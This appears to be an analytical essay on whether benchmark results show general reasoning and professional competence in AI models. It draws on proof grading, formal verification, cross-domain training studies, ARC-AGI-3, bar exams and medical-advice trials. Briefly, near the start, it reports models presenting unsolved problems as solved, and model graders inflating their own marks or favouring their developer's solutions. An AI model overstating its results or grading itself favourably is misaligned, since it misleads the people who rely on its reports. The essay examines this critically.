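Flawed logic was the most common cause of failure. Models often treated a pattern in small cases as a general rule, and o3-mini frequently dismissed essential steps as "trivial". The models' answers almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't solved one. In one case QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly deduced that every even number met the conditions of a problem, then gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this mistake to reinforcement learning that rewards a single, clearly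 marked answer. DeepSeek's training method has the same feature.

These results are now out of date. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 Olympiad, which also required full proofs of newly written problems. This is good evidence for Premise 1, at least for contest mathematics, because a solution cannot get full marks without a sound written argument. It also counts against the idea that training on final answers must leave a model unable to write proofs.

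The evidence depends on accurate marking, however. Petrov and colleagues also tried using models as graders, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini awarded its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders had given them 0.9. o4-mini was much closer to the human marks, but it favored solutions by OpenAI's models, giving them 41.3% more points. The close match between GPT-5.4's marks and those of human reviewers suggests that newer models grade better, but AI grading can still be unreliable. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) warns that an AI grader's results depend on the choice of model, the marking scheme and the wording of the instructions. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, still describe checking proofs as mainly a job for human experts.

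Another approach is to use proofs in a form so simple that a program can check every line. Arkoudas and Batzoglou did this in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) with ProofGrid, a suite of 15 tasks on which they tested 24 models. Most of the tasks use propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". For example, to prove "not A" from the premises "if A then B" and "not B", one can assume A, derive B from the first premise, which contradicts the second, and conclude that A is false. Models have to write proofs like this (usually much longer ones), find errors in given proofs, and restore missing parts. The problems use abstract symbols, so knowledge of mathematics helps little. The checker ignores small slips of notation and reports the first real error.

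On one proof-writing task, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, although o4-mini had reportedly scored 99.5% for its final answers on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found rapid progress overall. The strongest systems now do well on several of the basic tasks and often plan a proof well even when they make mistakes carrying it out, but no model solved the hardest tasks.

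They also found that models often write a faulty step in the middle of a proof and then reject the same step when they see it alone. In the example above, this would be like concluding A from B and "if A then B", then correctly explaining, when asked separately, why that is a fallacy. People also make mistakes that they would catch in someone else's work, but the finding still matters for Premise 1 because it means that a model's success at judging single inferences is weak evidence that its longer arguments are sound. Likewise, a bad step in a long proof does not show that the model lacks the relevant rule.

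### What a formal proof guarantees

ProofGrid's language is too limited for most mathematics, but Lean can express almost any modern theorem. When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in the code, which rules out many ordinary mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three AI-written mathematical manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). They came from a group without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi.

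A proof can still be worthless if the formal statement doesn't match the original problem. If a translator mistakenly wrote that a number n is both greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean would accept a proof of any claim about n, because no number meets both conditions. A translator can also make a true theorem false by leaving out a condition, or a hard theorem easy by adding one. Whoever checks the translation therefore has to read the definitions as well as the statement.

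A formal proof also does not guarantee that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while the original expression is 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. The model produced a valid proof using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's check of that proof confirmed the theorem but did not validate the original argument.

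Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between a paper and its Lean code in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" in finite time. It published both a paper and Lean code. One result in the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. Another estimate differs in both content and method of proof.

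None of this means that the theorem is false. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replies that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers who want to rely on the paper's intermediate results still have to check them in the usual way.

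Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a computer program will eventually stop, and no algorithm can solve it for every program. Their argument concerns methods that must work on every possible text, so a mathematician may still be able to confirm that a particular statement is right.

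In a Lean benchmark, people often need to check only that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. The benchmark supplies that statement, which may be only a few lines long, and Lean's kernel checks the proof, however long it is. If the statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, there is little doubt that the steps are sound. This doesn't show that the model worked them out, because Lean also accepts memorized proofs, so the benchmark still needs problems that are new to the model.

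## Whether skill at code and proof carries over to other reasoning

A system that solves programming and proof tasks with sound reasoning may still reason badly about contracts, drug trials or unfamiliar puzzles, which would make Premise 2 false. Researchers have studied whether the skill carries over by examining correlations between models' scores, training a model on one field and testing it on others, and giving models tasks they have had little chance to practice.

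### Correlations across models

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people's test scores more than a century ago. They study it with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests. In the simplest version there is only one factor:

score on a test = loading × factor + a part specific to that test

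If every quantity is on a standard scale, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor. Its square is the share of the variation in test scores that the factor accounts for. Suppose benchmarks in code, law and medicine have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The factor accounts for 81%, 64% and 49% of the variation in their scores. The correlation between code and law should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, between code and medicine 0.63, and between law and medicine 0.56. In practice, researchers start with the correlations and estimate the loadings from them. If one factor accounts for much of the variation across many different tests, psychologists call it a general factor.

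Ilić and Gignac (2024) reported a general factor among language models, a conclusion that Kearns (2025) disputes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. By Kearns's account, Ilić and Gignac used 591 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. They expected to find separate abilities like those in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, but no such structure fitted the scores. The structure that did fit had one factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, and another, which they called "Artificial General Ability", on which every test had a substantial loading. The average loading on this second factor was 0.81, and it accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

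This is roughly what one would expect to see if Premise 2 were true. But the models in such a sample differ greatly in size, and larger models tend to be better at most things. Four imaginary models show why this matters:

| Size | Code score | Law score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 45 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 75 |

The code and law scores are perfectly correlated, but the code score is always 20 times the model's size, and the law score is always 15 plus 15 times its size. Controlling for size means checking whether models that score higher on code than their size predicts also score higher than predicted on law. Here every model scores exactly as its size predicts on both, so no variation remains to correlate.

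The four models' scores do not show that code and law depend on separate abilities. Larger models might have a stronger general ability to reason, which improves both scores. Removing the effect of size would then remove the effect of the ability Premise 2 is about. Or larger models might have room to learn more programming tricks and more case law. The scores fit both explanations equally well. A fifth model of size 3, given extra training in code and scoring 75 on it, would help test whether skill at code carries over to law. If its law score were still 60, the extra skill would not have carried over, while a score of 70 would suggest that some of it had.

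Kearns tried to separate size from ability in real data, using 4,395 models from the same leaderboard and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The questions range from spotting sarcasm to keeping track of objects that people swap. Kearns measured size by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Subtracting what size would predict lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. So real models, unlike the imaginary ones, have a good deal in common that their size does not explain.

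Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model". In ordinary factor analysis, a score depends only on hidden abilities and a part specific to the test. Kearns's model also lets size influence the abilities, and it replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve because scores level off near the guessing rate and near 100%. In ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a stand-in for size.

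The results do not support such a strong conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So the curve seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The three factors can also correlate with one another, so a general factor might lie above them, as it does in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Finally, the structured model's advantage in predicting scores on held-out tasks was not statistically significant.

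The factors also don't match familiar categories of ability. One has high loadings on counting objects and understanding dates, but also on recommending movies. Another combines spotting formal fallacies with understanding jokes. If such groupings held up in other data, a model's skill at one kind of logic problem might predict its understanding of jokes better than its skill at another kind of logic problem. That would weaken the case for treating a score in one field as a measure of general reasoning.

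Epoch AI's Capabilities Index extends the idea of a shared component by condensing dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, using the values that best reproduce the observed scores. The ranking agrees well with other impressions of which models are strongest, so the benchmarks have much in common. But the index assumes a single scale, and it combines models from different years. Newer models have usually had more computing power, data and training in every field that developers care about, so they would move up the index even if no single reasoning ability lay behind all the scores.

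### Training on one field and testing on others

Training experiments give better evidence about the cause. Extra training on a single field doesn't change a model's size, so size cannot explain any change in its scores in other fields.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics problems alone. Some copies learned by imitating worked solutions that a larger model had written. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. The table shows the scores in percent, using the imitation copy that did better at mathematics.

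| Test | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every other score, including programming by 10.9 points. Imitation raised the mathematics score nearly as much but made the model worse at programming, medicine and following instructions. Huan and colleagues saw a similar contrast in more than 20 existing models. Most of the models that were strong at mathematics had not improved in other fields, and models trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by imitation. The researchers' explanation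 is that imitation damages a model's existing abilities by changing its internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning does.

The amount of transfer depends heavily on the planning test. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index:

transferability = average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain on mathematics × 100

They report an index of 79.6 for the reinforcement-learning copy on the four tests of science, programming, planning and medicine. A relative gain is the improvement divided by the original score, so the rise in planning from 10.7 to 65.4 counts as 511%, compared with 7% for medicine, and planning dominates the index. The imitation copy gained just as much in planning, which suggests that the original model may have failed partly because it did not answer in the expected form. On the other three tests, the reinforcement-learning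 copy gained 9.5 points on average, compared with 26 in mathematics, which is real transfer but much less than the index suggests.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took 3,000 problems from each of six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They used reinforcement learning to train versions of Qwen2.5, an earlier Alibaba model, on each field alone and on all six together. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the model was trained on a different field, but scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the training included that field. The pattern was much the same with 7 billion parameters as with 32 billion.

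Transfer also depended on difficulty. Training in other fields raised scores on easier tests such as HumanEval, but it helped much less on harder tests in the same fields and almost not at all on the hardest. Training on harder mathematics problems could even hurt coding performance. Compared with training on a mixture of difficulties, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered its HumanEval score from 82.3% to 73.1%.

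Cheng and colleagues also compared their model, after training on all six fields, with others built on the same base, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, which specialized in mathematics. In the 32-billion-parameter versions, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 89.8% on a standard mathematics test and 0.5% on zebra puzzles, in which clues such as "the baker lives next to the red house" determine who lives where. The model with broader training scored 86.0% and 45.2%. A person who was excellent at competition mathematics would find zebra puzzles easy, but Open-Reasoner-Zero failed almost all of them despite its high mathematics score.

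A more recent experiment covers fewer fields but has more detailed results. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 problems from one field at a time. The table shows the rise in each score, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
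| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but skill at mathematics carried over only weakly to the other subjects. Some of that weak transfer may not reflect better reasoning. On GPQA, a science test with four choices per question, guessing would score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer, and reached only 19.6% after mathematics training. A model could make that gain just by learning to finish its answers properly.

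Training in one field can also lower performance in another. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. In the opposite order, it reached 40.8%, slightly higher than with science alone. The drop would be odd if the science and mathematics scores both depended on a single reasoning ability, though the model may have lost knowledge or habits of answering rather than any ability to reason.

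### Whether mathematics and code are special

Premise 2 concerns skill at particular kinds of task, so it matters whether training on those tasks has effects that other training does not. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model's HumanEval score rose by 24.4 points after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, 25.7 points after training on questions from the web, and 23.8 points after training on chat conversations. The mathematics problems and web questions included almost no programming. Because the three gains are similar, the gain from mathematics problems may not show that mathematical training in particular transfers to code.

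Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, found that Qwen3.5-4B did better on reasoning problems after training on games than after training on mathematics or code. They used reinforcement learning to train it on 100 games, and it then got 63.5% right on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated reasoning problems. Some of those problems are themselves games, which may have helped.

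One explanation is that reinforcement learning often brings out what a model already learned from the text it was first trained on, and that many kinds of practice can do this. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this happens in mathematics, code and science, which are common in that text. On the 2024 Invitational Examination, their original 7-billion-parameter model had caught up with the trained one by 64 attempts at each problem. Training had mostly made the model better at finding, on the first try, solutions it could already reach. Cheng and colleagues also cite experiments in which even random rewards raised mathematics scores, so a large gain in mathematics after practice on logic puzzles is weak evidence that skill in logic carried over.

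The gains still have value under this explanation, because the models did reason better. On a mathematics test in *Where and What to Reward?*, the model made reasoning errors on 26.6% of the problems before training and on 19.6% to 21.6% afterward, while badly formatted answers were rare throughout. The models may have learned to work through a problem patiently and check the result, which would be useful in law or medicine too. But if chat conversations or games can teach the same habits, a high coding score is only one of many signs that a model has them.

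In some experiments, skill transfers better from mathematics to code than from code to mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports on models trained to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematical answers also made them better at picking good programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. One suggested reason is that faulty unit tests make the training signal less reliable. Another paper shows transfer only within mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical claims improved from 83% to 88% accuracy on grade-school math problems.

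All of these gains are on tasks with checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* also compared trained models on open-ended requests. Models with nearly identical accuracy on checkable tasks scored anywhere from 29.9 to 61.2 on one open-ended test, depending on how they had been trained. Accuracy on problems with a single right answer is a poor guide to whether a model can write a persuasive legal argument.

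### Whether the experiments apply to frontier models

Huan, Cheng, Yang and their colleagues trained models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Cheng's and Yang's single-field experiments each used only a few thousand problems. The leading commercial systems are probably far larger, and their developers train them for much longer. There are reasons to expect more transfer in such systems, but also to distrust the comparison altogether.

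If Cheng and colleagues are right that transfer works best in fields that are common in a model's pretraining data, frontier models should benefit more widely, because their pretraining data covers almost every field in more depth. Legal reasoning might then improve with training on code, as mathematics did with training on logic. But the transfer pattern hardly changed between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the only sizes these experiments compared. The models that Huan, Cheng and Yang trained also all belong to the Qwen family, which responds unusually strongly to random rewards, so the results may not hold even for other small models.

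A developer could settle much of this question by training one copy of a frontier model on code alone, another on an equal amount of something else, and publishing both sets of scores. Until then, the small-model experiments are good evidence that transfer can happen and that it can fail badly, but they are not a reliable guide to how much transfer occurs in a system like GPT-6 Astra.

### Tasks that models have not practiced

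Premise 2 also covers unfamiliar kinds of task. François Chollet, a computer scientist, made these central to his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines it as efficiency in acquiring skills. His full definition is technical, but a simplified version is:

intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

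Generalizing is difficult when a task differs a lot from what the system has practiced. Suppose two systems with the same built-in knowledge both learn to win 80% of their matches at a new board game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10,000. By Chollet's definition, the first is much more intelligent. Benchmarks usually report only skill, so if a model scored 90% on coding tasks after practicing on millions of similar ones, its intelligence by this definition might be low, and readers couldn't tell from the score.

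For familiar tasks, users can reasonably judge a system by what it can do, however much practice it needed. This reasoning doesn't extend to unfamiliar tasks, because the system has had no chance to practice them.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to test this directly. In the latest, ARC-AGI-3, a system enters small game-like environments without being told the rules or the goal, and must work out both by trial and error. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best model scored 0.50% when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On September 3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% on another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its working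 memory.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% can be read in two ways. One is that Astra could solve nearly all of the environments but the standard harness limited it, just as a person who reasons well might fail to explore a maze without taking notes. The other is that OpenAI's engineers deserve some of the credit. Deciding what to remember is part of coping with an unfamiliar situation, and the model has less to do if people have worked that out in advance. Someone who used Astra with different software might get a score closer to the lower figure.

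GlyphBench shows how much a model's score can depend on the way a game is displayed and on the harness. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol play Craftax, a survival game, five times under each set of conditions. Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when the game was displayed as a grid of text symbols, 3.7% with images, and 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions. They also compared a basic harness with one that kept an organized memory of plans and landmarks. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol reached 15.8% with the organized memory, while its results with the basic harness had leveled off near 11%. But the memory harness also gave advice about the current stage of the game, so the improvement was not all due to better memory.

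The same distinction could help interpret the ARC-AGI-3 result. If OpenAI's memory features would help equally with a tax dispute or a chemistry experiment, it is reasonable to count them as part of a generally capable system. If they help only with environments like those in ARC-AGI-3, the 99.9% result applies only to such environments. Running the same harness, unchanged, on several other kinds of unfamiliar task could test this.

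Even the lower figure is a large improvement in six months, and memorized answers can't easily explain it if the test environments have stayed private. But it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks than the March result would have been, because once a benchmark is public, developers can build similar environments and train on them. Cheng and colleagues included tasks from the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks in their training data. Doing the same for ARC-AGI-3 would not be cheating, but the format would no longer be new to the model, and in Chollet's formula the model's experience would have increased along with its skill.

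Invented languages are another way to test models on unfamiliar material. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave several models the rules of made-up languages but no examples of correct output. To test the claim mentioned in the title, that language models only recombine superficial patterns in text, they designed rules that make the correct answer look unlike ordinary writing. One rule requires an extra, irrelevant verb for each normal one. There is also a translation task in which the answer shares no characters with the prompt.

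Researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and a Qwen model with and without its "thinking" mode, collecting 50 outputs for each rule. In one experiment, they gave the models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When they told GPT-4o to ignore the list and write an ordinary English story, rare pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in its typical story. When they told it that the list contained the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the share rose to 57%. The list was the same both times, so the model was responding to what the instruction meant. Llama showed no reliable difference between the two conditions. On the hardest translation task, some models gave exactly correct answers and others failed.

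This is good evidence against the claim in the title, but much weaker evidence for Premise 2. Zimmerman and colleagues wanted to know whether models can follow such rules at all, which occasional success is enough to establish. They say they are not trying to show that models are general reasoners. They did not examine whether models that are better at code are also better at invented languages, and five versions of four models would be too few to tell. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the failures are weak evidence about current systems.

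### Progress in many fields at once

The best argument for Premise 2 is that scores in many fields have risen together. The same few systems have improved at programming, Olympiad proofs, science questions, medical exams and, most recently, exploring unfamiliar games. Earlier AI systems were narrower. A chess program could beat the world champion but could not answer a legal question. If today's skills were separate, it would be surprising for them all to improve in the same models at about the same time. A shared ability to reason would explain this simply, and the training experiments confirm that practice in one field can help in others.

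Developers, however, train models on many fields at once, and Cheng and colleagues show how well this can work. A model they trained on all six fields did about as well in each as models trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. Its scores rose on both logic and table questions, even though training on other fields had done little for either. Someone who saw only the final scores might have credited the model with a general reasoning ability, when it had needed separate practice in each field.

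A defender of Premise 2 can fairly answer that people also learn law by studying it, and nobody thinks less of a lawyer's reasoning for that. A system that has trained in law and does well on new legal problems is competent at solving legal problems, whatever caused it. But the evidence for that competence is its performance on law, and its coding score adds little. The coding score would be most useful in a field where nobody has trained or tested the system, but in small models, transfer has been least dependable in such fields. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also reports that the benefit to other fields varies sharply with the field a model trains on.

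A joint rise would be much stronger evidence if it included fields that developers had left out of training, but outsiders rarely know which fields those are. ARC-AGI-3 came close to being such a field when it was new. The best model then scored 0.50%, while models were already doing very well on coding and competition mathematics. That result counts against the idea that skill at code and proof automatically brings skill at unfamiliar tasks. Scores since then show that the same general kind of system can acquire the missing skill quickly, but not whether it did so by improving at reasoning in general or by practicing this kind of task.

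## Licensing exams and professional work

Premise 3 links success on set tasks to the rest of a practitioner's work. Exams for doctors and lawyers seem a promising way to test this link, because both professions use them to decide who may practise.

The exam is only part of the decision to license someone. Candidates have usually spent years in medical or law school, and new doctors treat patients under supervision. As adults, they have also dealt with people who are worried, forgetful or dishonest. The exam samples their knowledge and their ability to apply it to short written cases, and the pass mark sets a minimum for practice. Examiners don't need to test whether a candidate notices that a patient is hiding something, because teachers and supervisors have had years to find out.

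### What a score means for a person and for a model

Measurement invariance is the condition that a score means the same thing in two populations. More exactly, members of the two populations who have the same amount of an ability must also have the same chance of getting each score:

P(score | ability, population) = P(score | ability)

An arithmetic test written in difficult English would fail this condition. A pupil who had just begun learning English would tend to score lower than a native speaker equally good at arithmetic.

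With a licensing exam, the error could favor the model. Suppose that skill at legal work runs from 0 to 10, and that average exam scores follow these invented equations:

people: score = 40 + 5 × skill

models: score = 80 + 1 × skill

A person who scores 85 has a skill of 9, but a model with the same score has a skill of 5. Even an unskilled model gets 80, because it has learned most of the rules the exam tests from text. Exam scores alone are not enough to discover this difference, which would require a separate measure of how well models do legal work.

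The argument that real exams lack invariance between people and models has three premises:

1. A pass is good evidence that a person can practise largely because nearly everyone who takes the exam also has training, supervision and ordinary experience.
2. Models can pass without these things, mainly by learning from enormous amounts of text.
3. Evidence that depends on a background is weaker when the background is missing.

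It follows that a pass is weaker evidence of fitness to practise for a model than for a person.

Few people would dispute the second premise. Oranje (2023), who runs assessment programs at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, wrote that he was surprised and disappointed when GPT-4 failed to get a perfect score on the US bar exam. He reasoned that anyone who could consult all the judicial expertise in the world should be able to work out the answers. He probably understates the exam's difficulty, since a candidate still has to apply the rules to unfamiliar facts. But a model acquires legal knowledge much more easily than a law student, who has a few years to learn it and takes the exam without books.

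The first premise is easier to challenge. A bar exam tests some legal reasoning directly, and that part of the score may mean the same for everyone. But premise 3 requires the exam to be an invariant measure of fitness to practise. An exam could be an invariant measure of legal knowledge, or even of reasoning about short cases, without meeting that requirement.

A better reply is to test the work itself instead of using an exam. Suppose a law firm gives a model 200 real requests for contracts, and senior lawyers who don't know who wrote the drafts would send 190 of them to clients unchanged. That is strong evidence that the model can draft contracts of this kind, whether or not it does so as a person would. The inference from these tasks to others like them rests on content validity, so it doesn't depend on whether the test-taker is a person or a model.

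The reply is sound, but only for the kind of work sampled. If a partner at the firm had already found out what each client wanted, the results don't show whether the model could have done so. The partner could reasonably guess whether a junior lawyer could do it from what people with that training can usually do, but she would have to test the model.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score in about the top 10% of test takers. Half of the exam is multiple choice and half is written. GPT-4's reported score was 298, and most states that use the exam require 270.

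OpenAI did not explain how it had turned 298 into a percentile, and the examiners publish no official percentiles. Eric Martínez, whose analysis Oranje cites, found that the figure roughly matches a chart for people who took the Illinois bar exam in February. Most February candidates have already failed in July, and they tend to score lower than other candidates. Martínez therefore estimated where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

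| Comparison group | Whole exam (percentile) | Written half (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90 | about 69 |
| July takers | about 68 | about 48 |
| First-time takers | about 62 | about 42 |
| First-time takers who passed | about 45 to 48 | about 15 |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, but its percentile falls when people who failed are excluded. Suppose that 62 of 100 first-time takers score below GPT-4, including all 30 who fail. Without those 30, 32 of the remaining 70 score below it, or 46%. A comparison with practising lawyers should include only people who passed, since people who fail can't become lawyers until they pass.

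The estimates are rough, because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a normal distribution and infer how widely they spread. The written scores are especially uncertain, because the researchers who graded GPT-4's essays, though lawyers, had neither the official marking guidelines nor the training that bar graders receive. The multiple-choice result is more certain, because Martínez repeated that half of the exam and got an average accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 75.7% originally. He also found that GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given worked examples and a detailed prompt. Among people who passed, those scores fall at about the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

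GPT-4 did worst, relative to qualified lawyers, on the half of the exam most like their work. This was a good reason in 2023 to doubt that it could do that work, but the model is now several generations old, and its successors would very probably score higher on both halves. Even a perfect score would not show how well they handle a client who has not yet worked out what the legal problem is.

### What exams predict in people

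Evidence from medicine suggests that licensing-exam scores partly predict how well people do their jobs. John Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied graduates of foreign medical schools practising in the United States. Patients in hospital with heart attacks or heart failure were less likely to die if their doctor had scored higher on a US licensing exam. In Canada, Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) found that doctors with low communication scores on a clinical skills exam later attracted more complaints. These are correlations, and may partly reflect better-scoring doctors working in better hospitals.

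The evidence from law is less encouraging. Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck, then at the University of California, Berkeley, asked lawyers, judges, clients and others what makes a lawyer effective, and identified 26 factors. These include legal research, analysis and writing, but also listening, negotiating, practical judgment, managing stress and seeing things from other people's point of view. Scores on the law school admission test were related to only a few of the factors, mainly the more academic ones. This is indirect evidence about licensing, since the test was for admission to law school rather than to the bar. But it does show that even among people, who share a great deal of background, a test of reasoning can fail to measure much of what makes someone good at the work.

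The medical correlations may not hold for models. A doctor who knows more has often worked harder, seen more patients and paid closer attention to them, and any of these could be why the patients survive. A model can acquire the knowledge without that effort, experience or attention. Before using licensing scores to predict how well models would serve people, researchers would need to compare several models' scores with what happens to the people they advise.

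### Medical advice to the public

A randomized study led by the University of Oxford comes close to doing this. Its senior author, Adam Mahdi, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmark articles, doubted that tidy exam questions were a good guide to how models would help real patients. According to a Reuters report, Newsmax's *Study* (2026), the researchers and a group of doctors wrote 10 medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They first gave the scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R. Then they recruited 1,298 people in Britain and assigned them either to consult a model about a scenario or to use their usual resources, such as a search engine. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance.

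| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group. They scored below the models working alone, and the difference was much greater for naming the condition (at least 60 percentage points) than for choosing what to do (at least 12), partly because the models were not very good at the second task. The models were better at identifying what was wrong than at judging how urgent it was, even when they had the whole scenario. They were also better at answering a written case than at helping a person who had to describe it.

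The conversations help explain the second gap. In a scenario describing gallstones, a participant told one model about "severe stomach pains" that had lasted an hour but left out how often the pain came and where it was, and the model suggested indigestion. In another scenario, the symptoms pointed to bleeding on the brain. When one participant wrote of the "worst headache ever", a model correctly advised going to hospital, but when another wrote of a "terrible" headache, a model advised lying down in a dark room. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) also reports that the models often mixed good and bad advice, and that participants struggled to tell them apart.

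One objection to the study is that people may describe an invented illness differently from their own, as Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out in a New York Times article on CNA Lifestyle, *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. Another is that the models are out of date. OpenAI told the newspaper that its current models were far better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, though these are the company's own figures. One could also object that the models' medical ability was not at fault, since about half of the mistakes seemed to come from the users.

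That last objection depends on what one counts as medical ability. Doctors also see patients who leave out an important symptom, and asking about it is part of their job. The study did not have doctors question the same participants, so it cannot show how much better they would have done. But medical training teaches doctors to pick out the relevant facts, and a model that can't do this needs someone else to do it. In an exam question, the writer has already done it.

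Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested this skill in newer models with four cases they wrote, which open with a vague or harmless-sounding message and become more alarming. In one, the patient first blames food poisoning for vomiting and only later mentions diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and strange breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. In July 2026 the researchers ran the cases on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, once without special instructions and once with a short set. The instructions were to ask the questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed before giving advice, correct dangerous plans, recommend the right level of care and leave a summary for a clinician.

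Without the instructions, the models gave home-care advice in their first reply, before the patient had answered anything, in 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model. With the instructions, they never did this, and the number of conversations with a usable summary rose from 0 to 10. Because the instructions were only a few sentences long, this change suggests that much of the problem was a habit of answering at once rather than an inability to interview. Even without the instructions, the models corrected dangerous plans, such as sleeping off the symptoms, in 8 of 9 cases.

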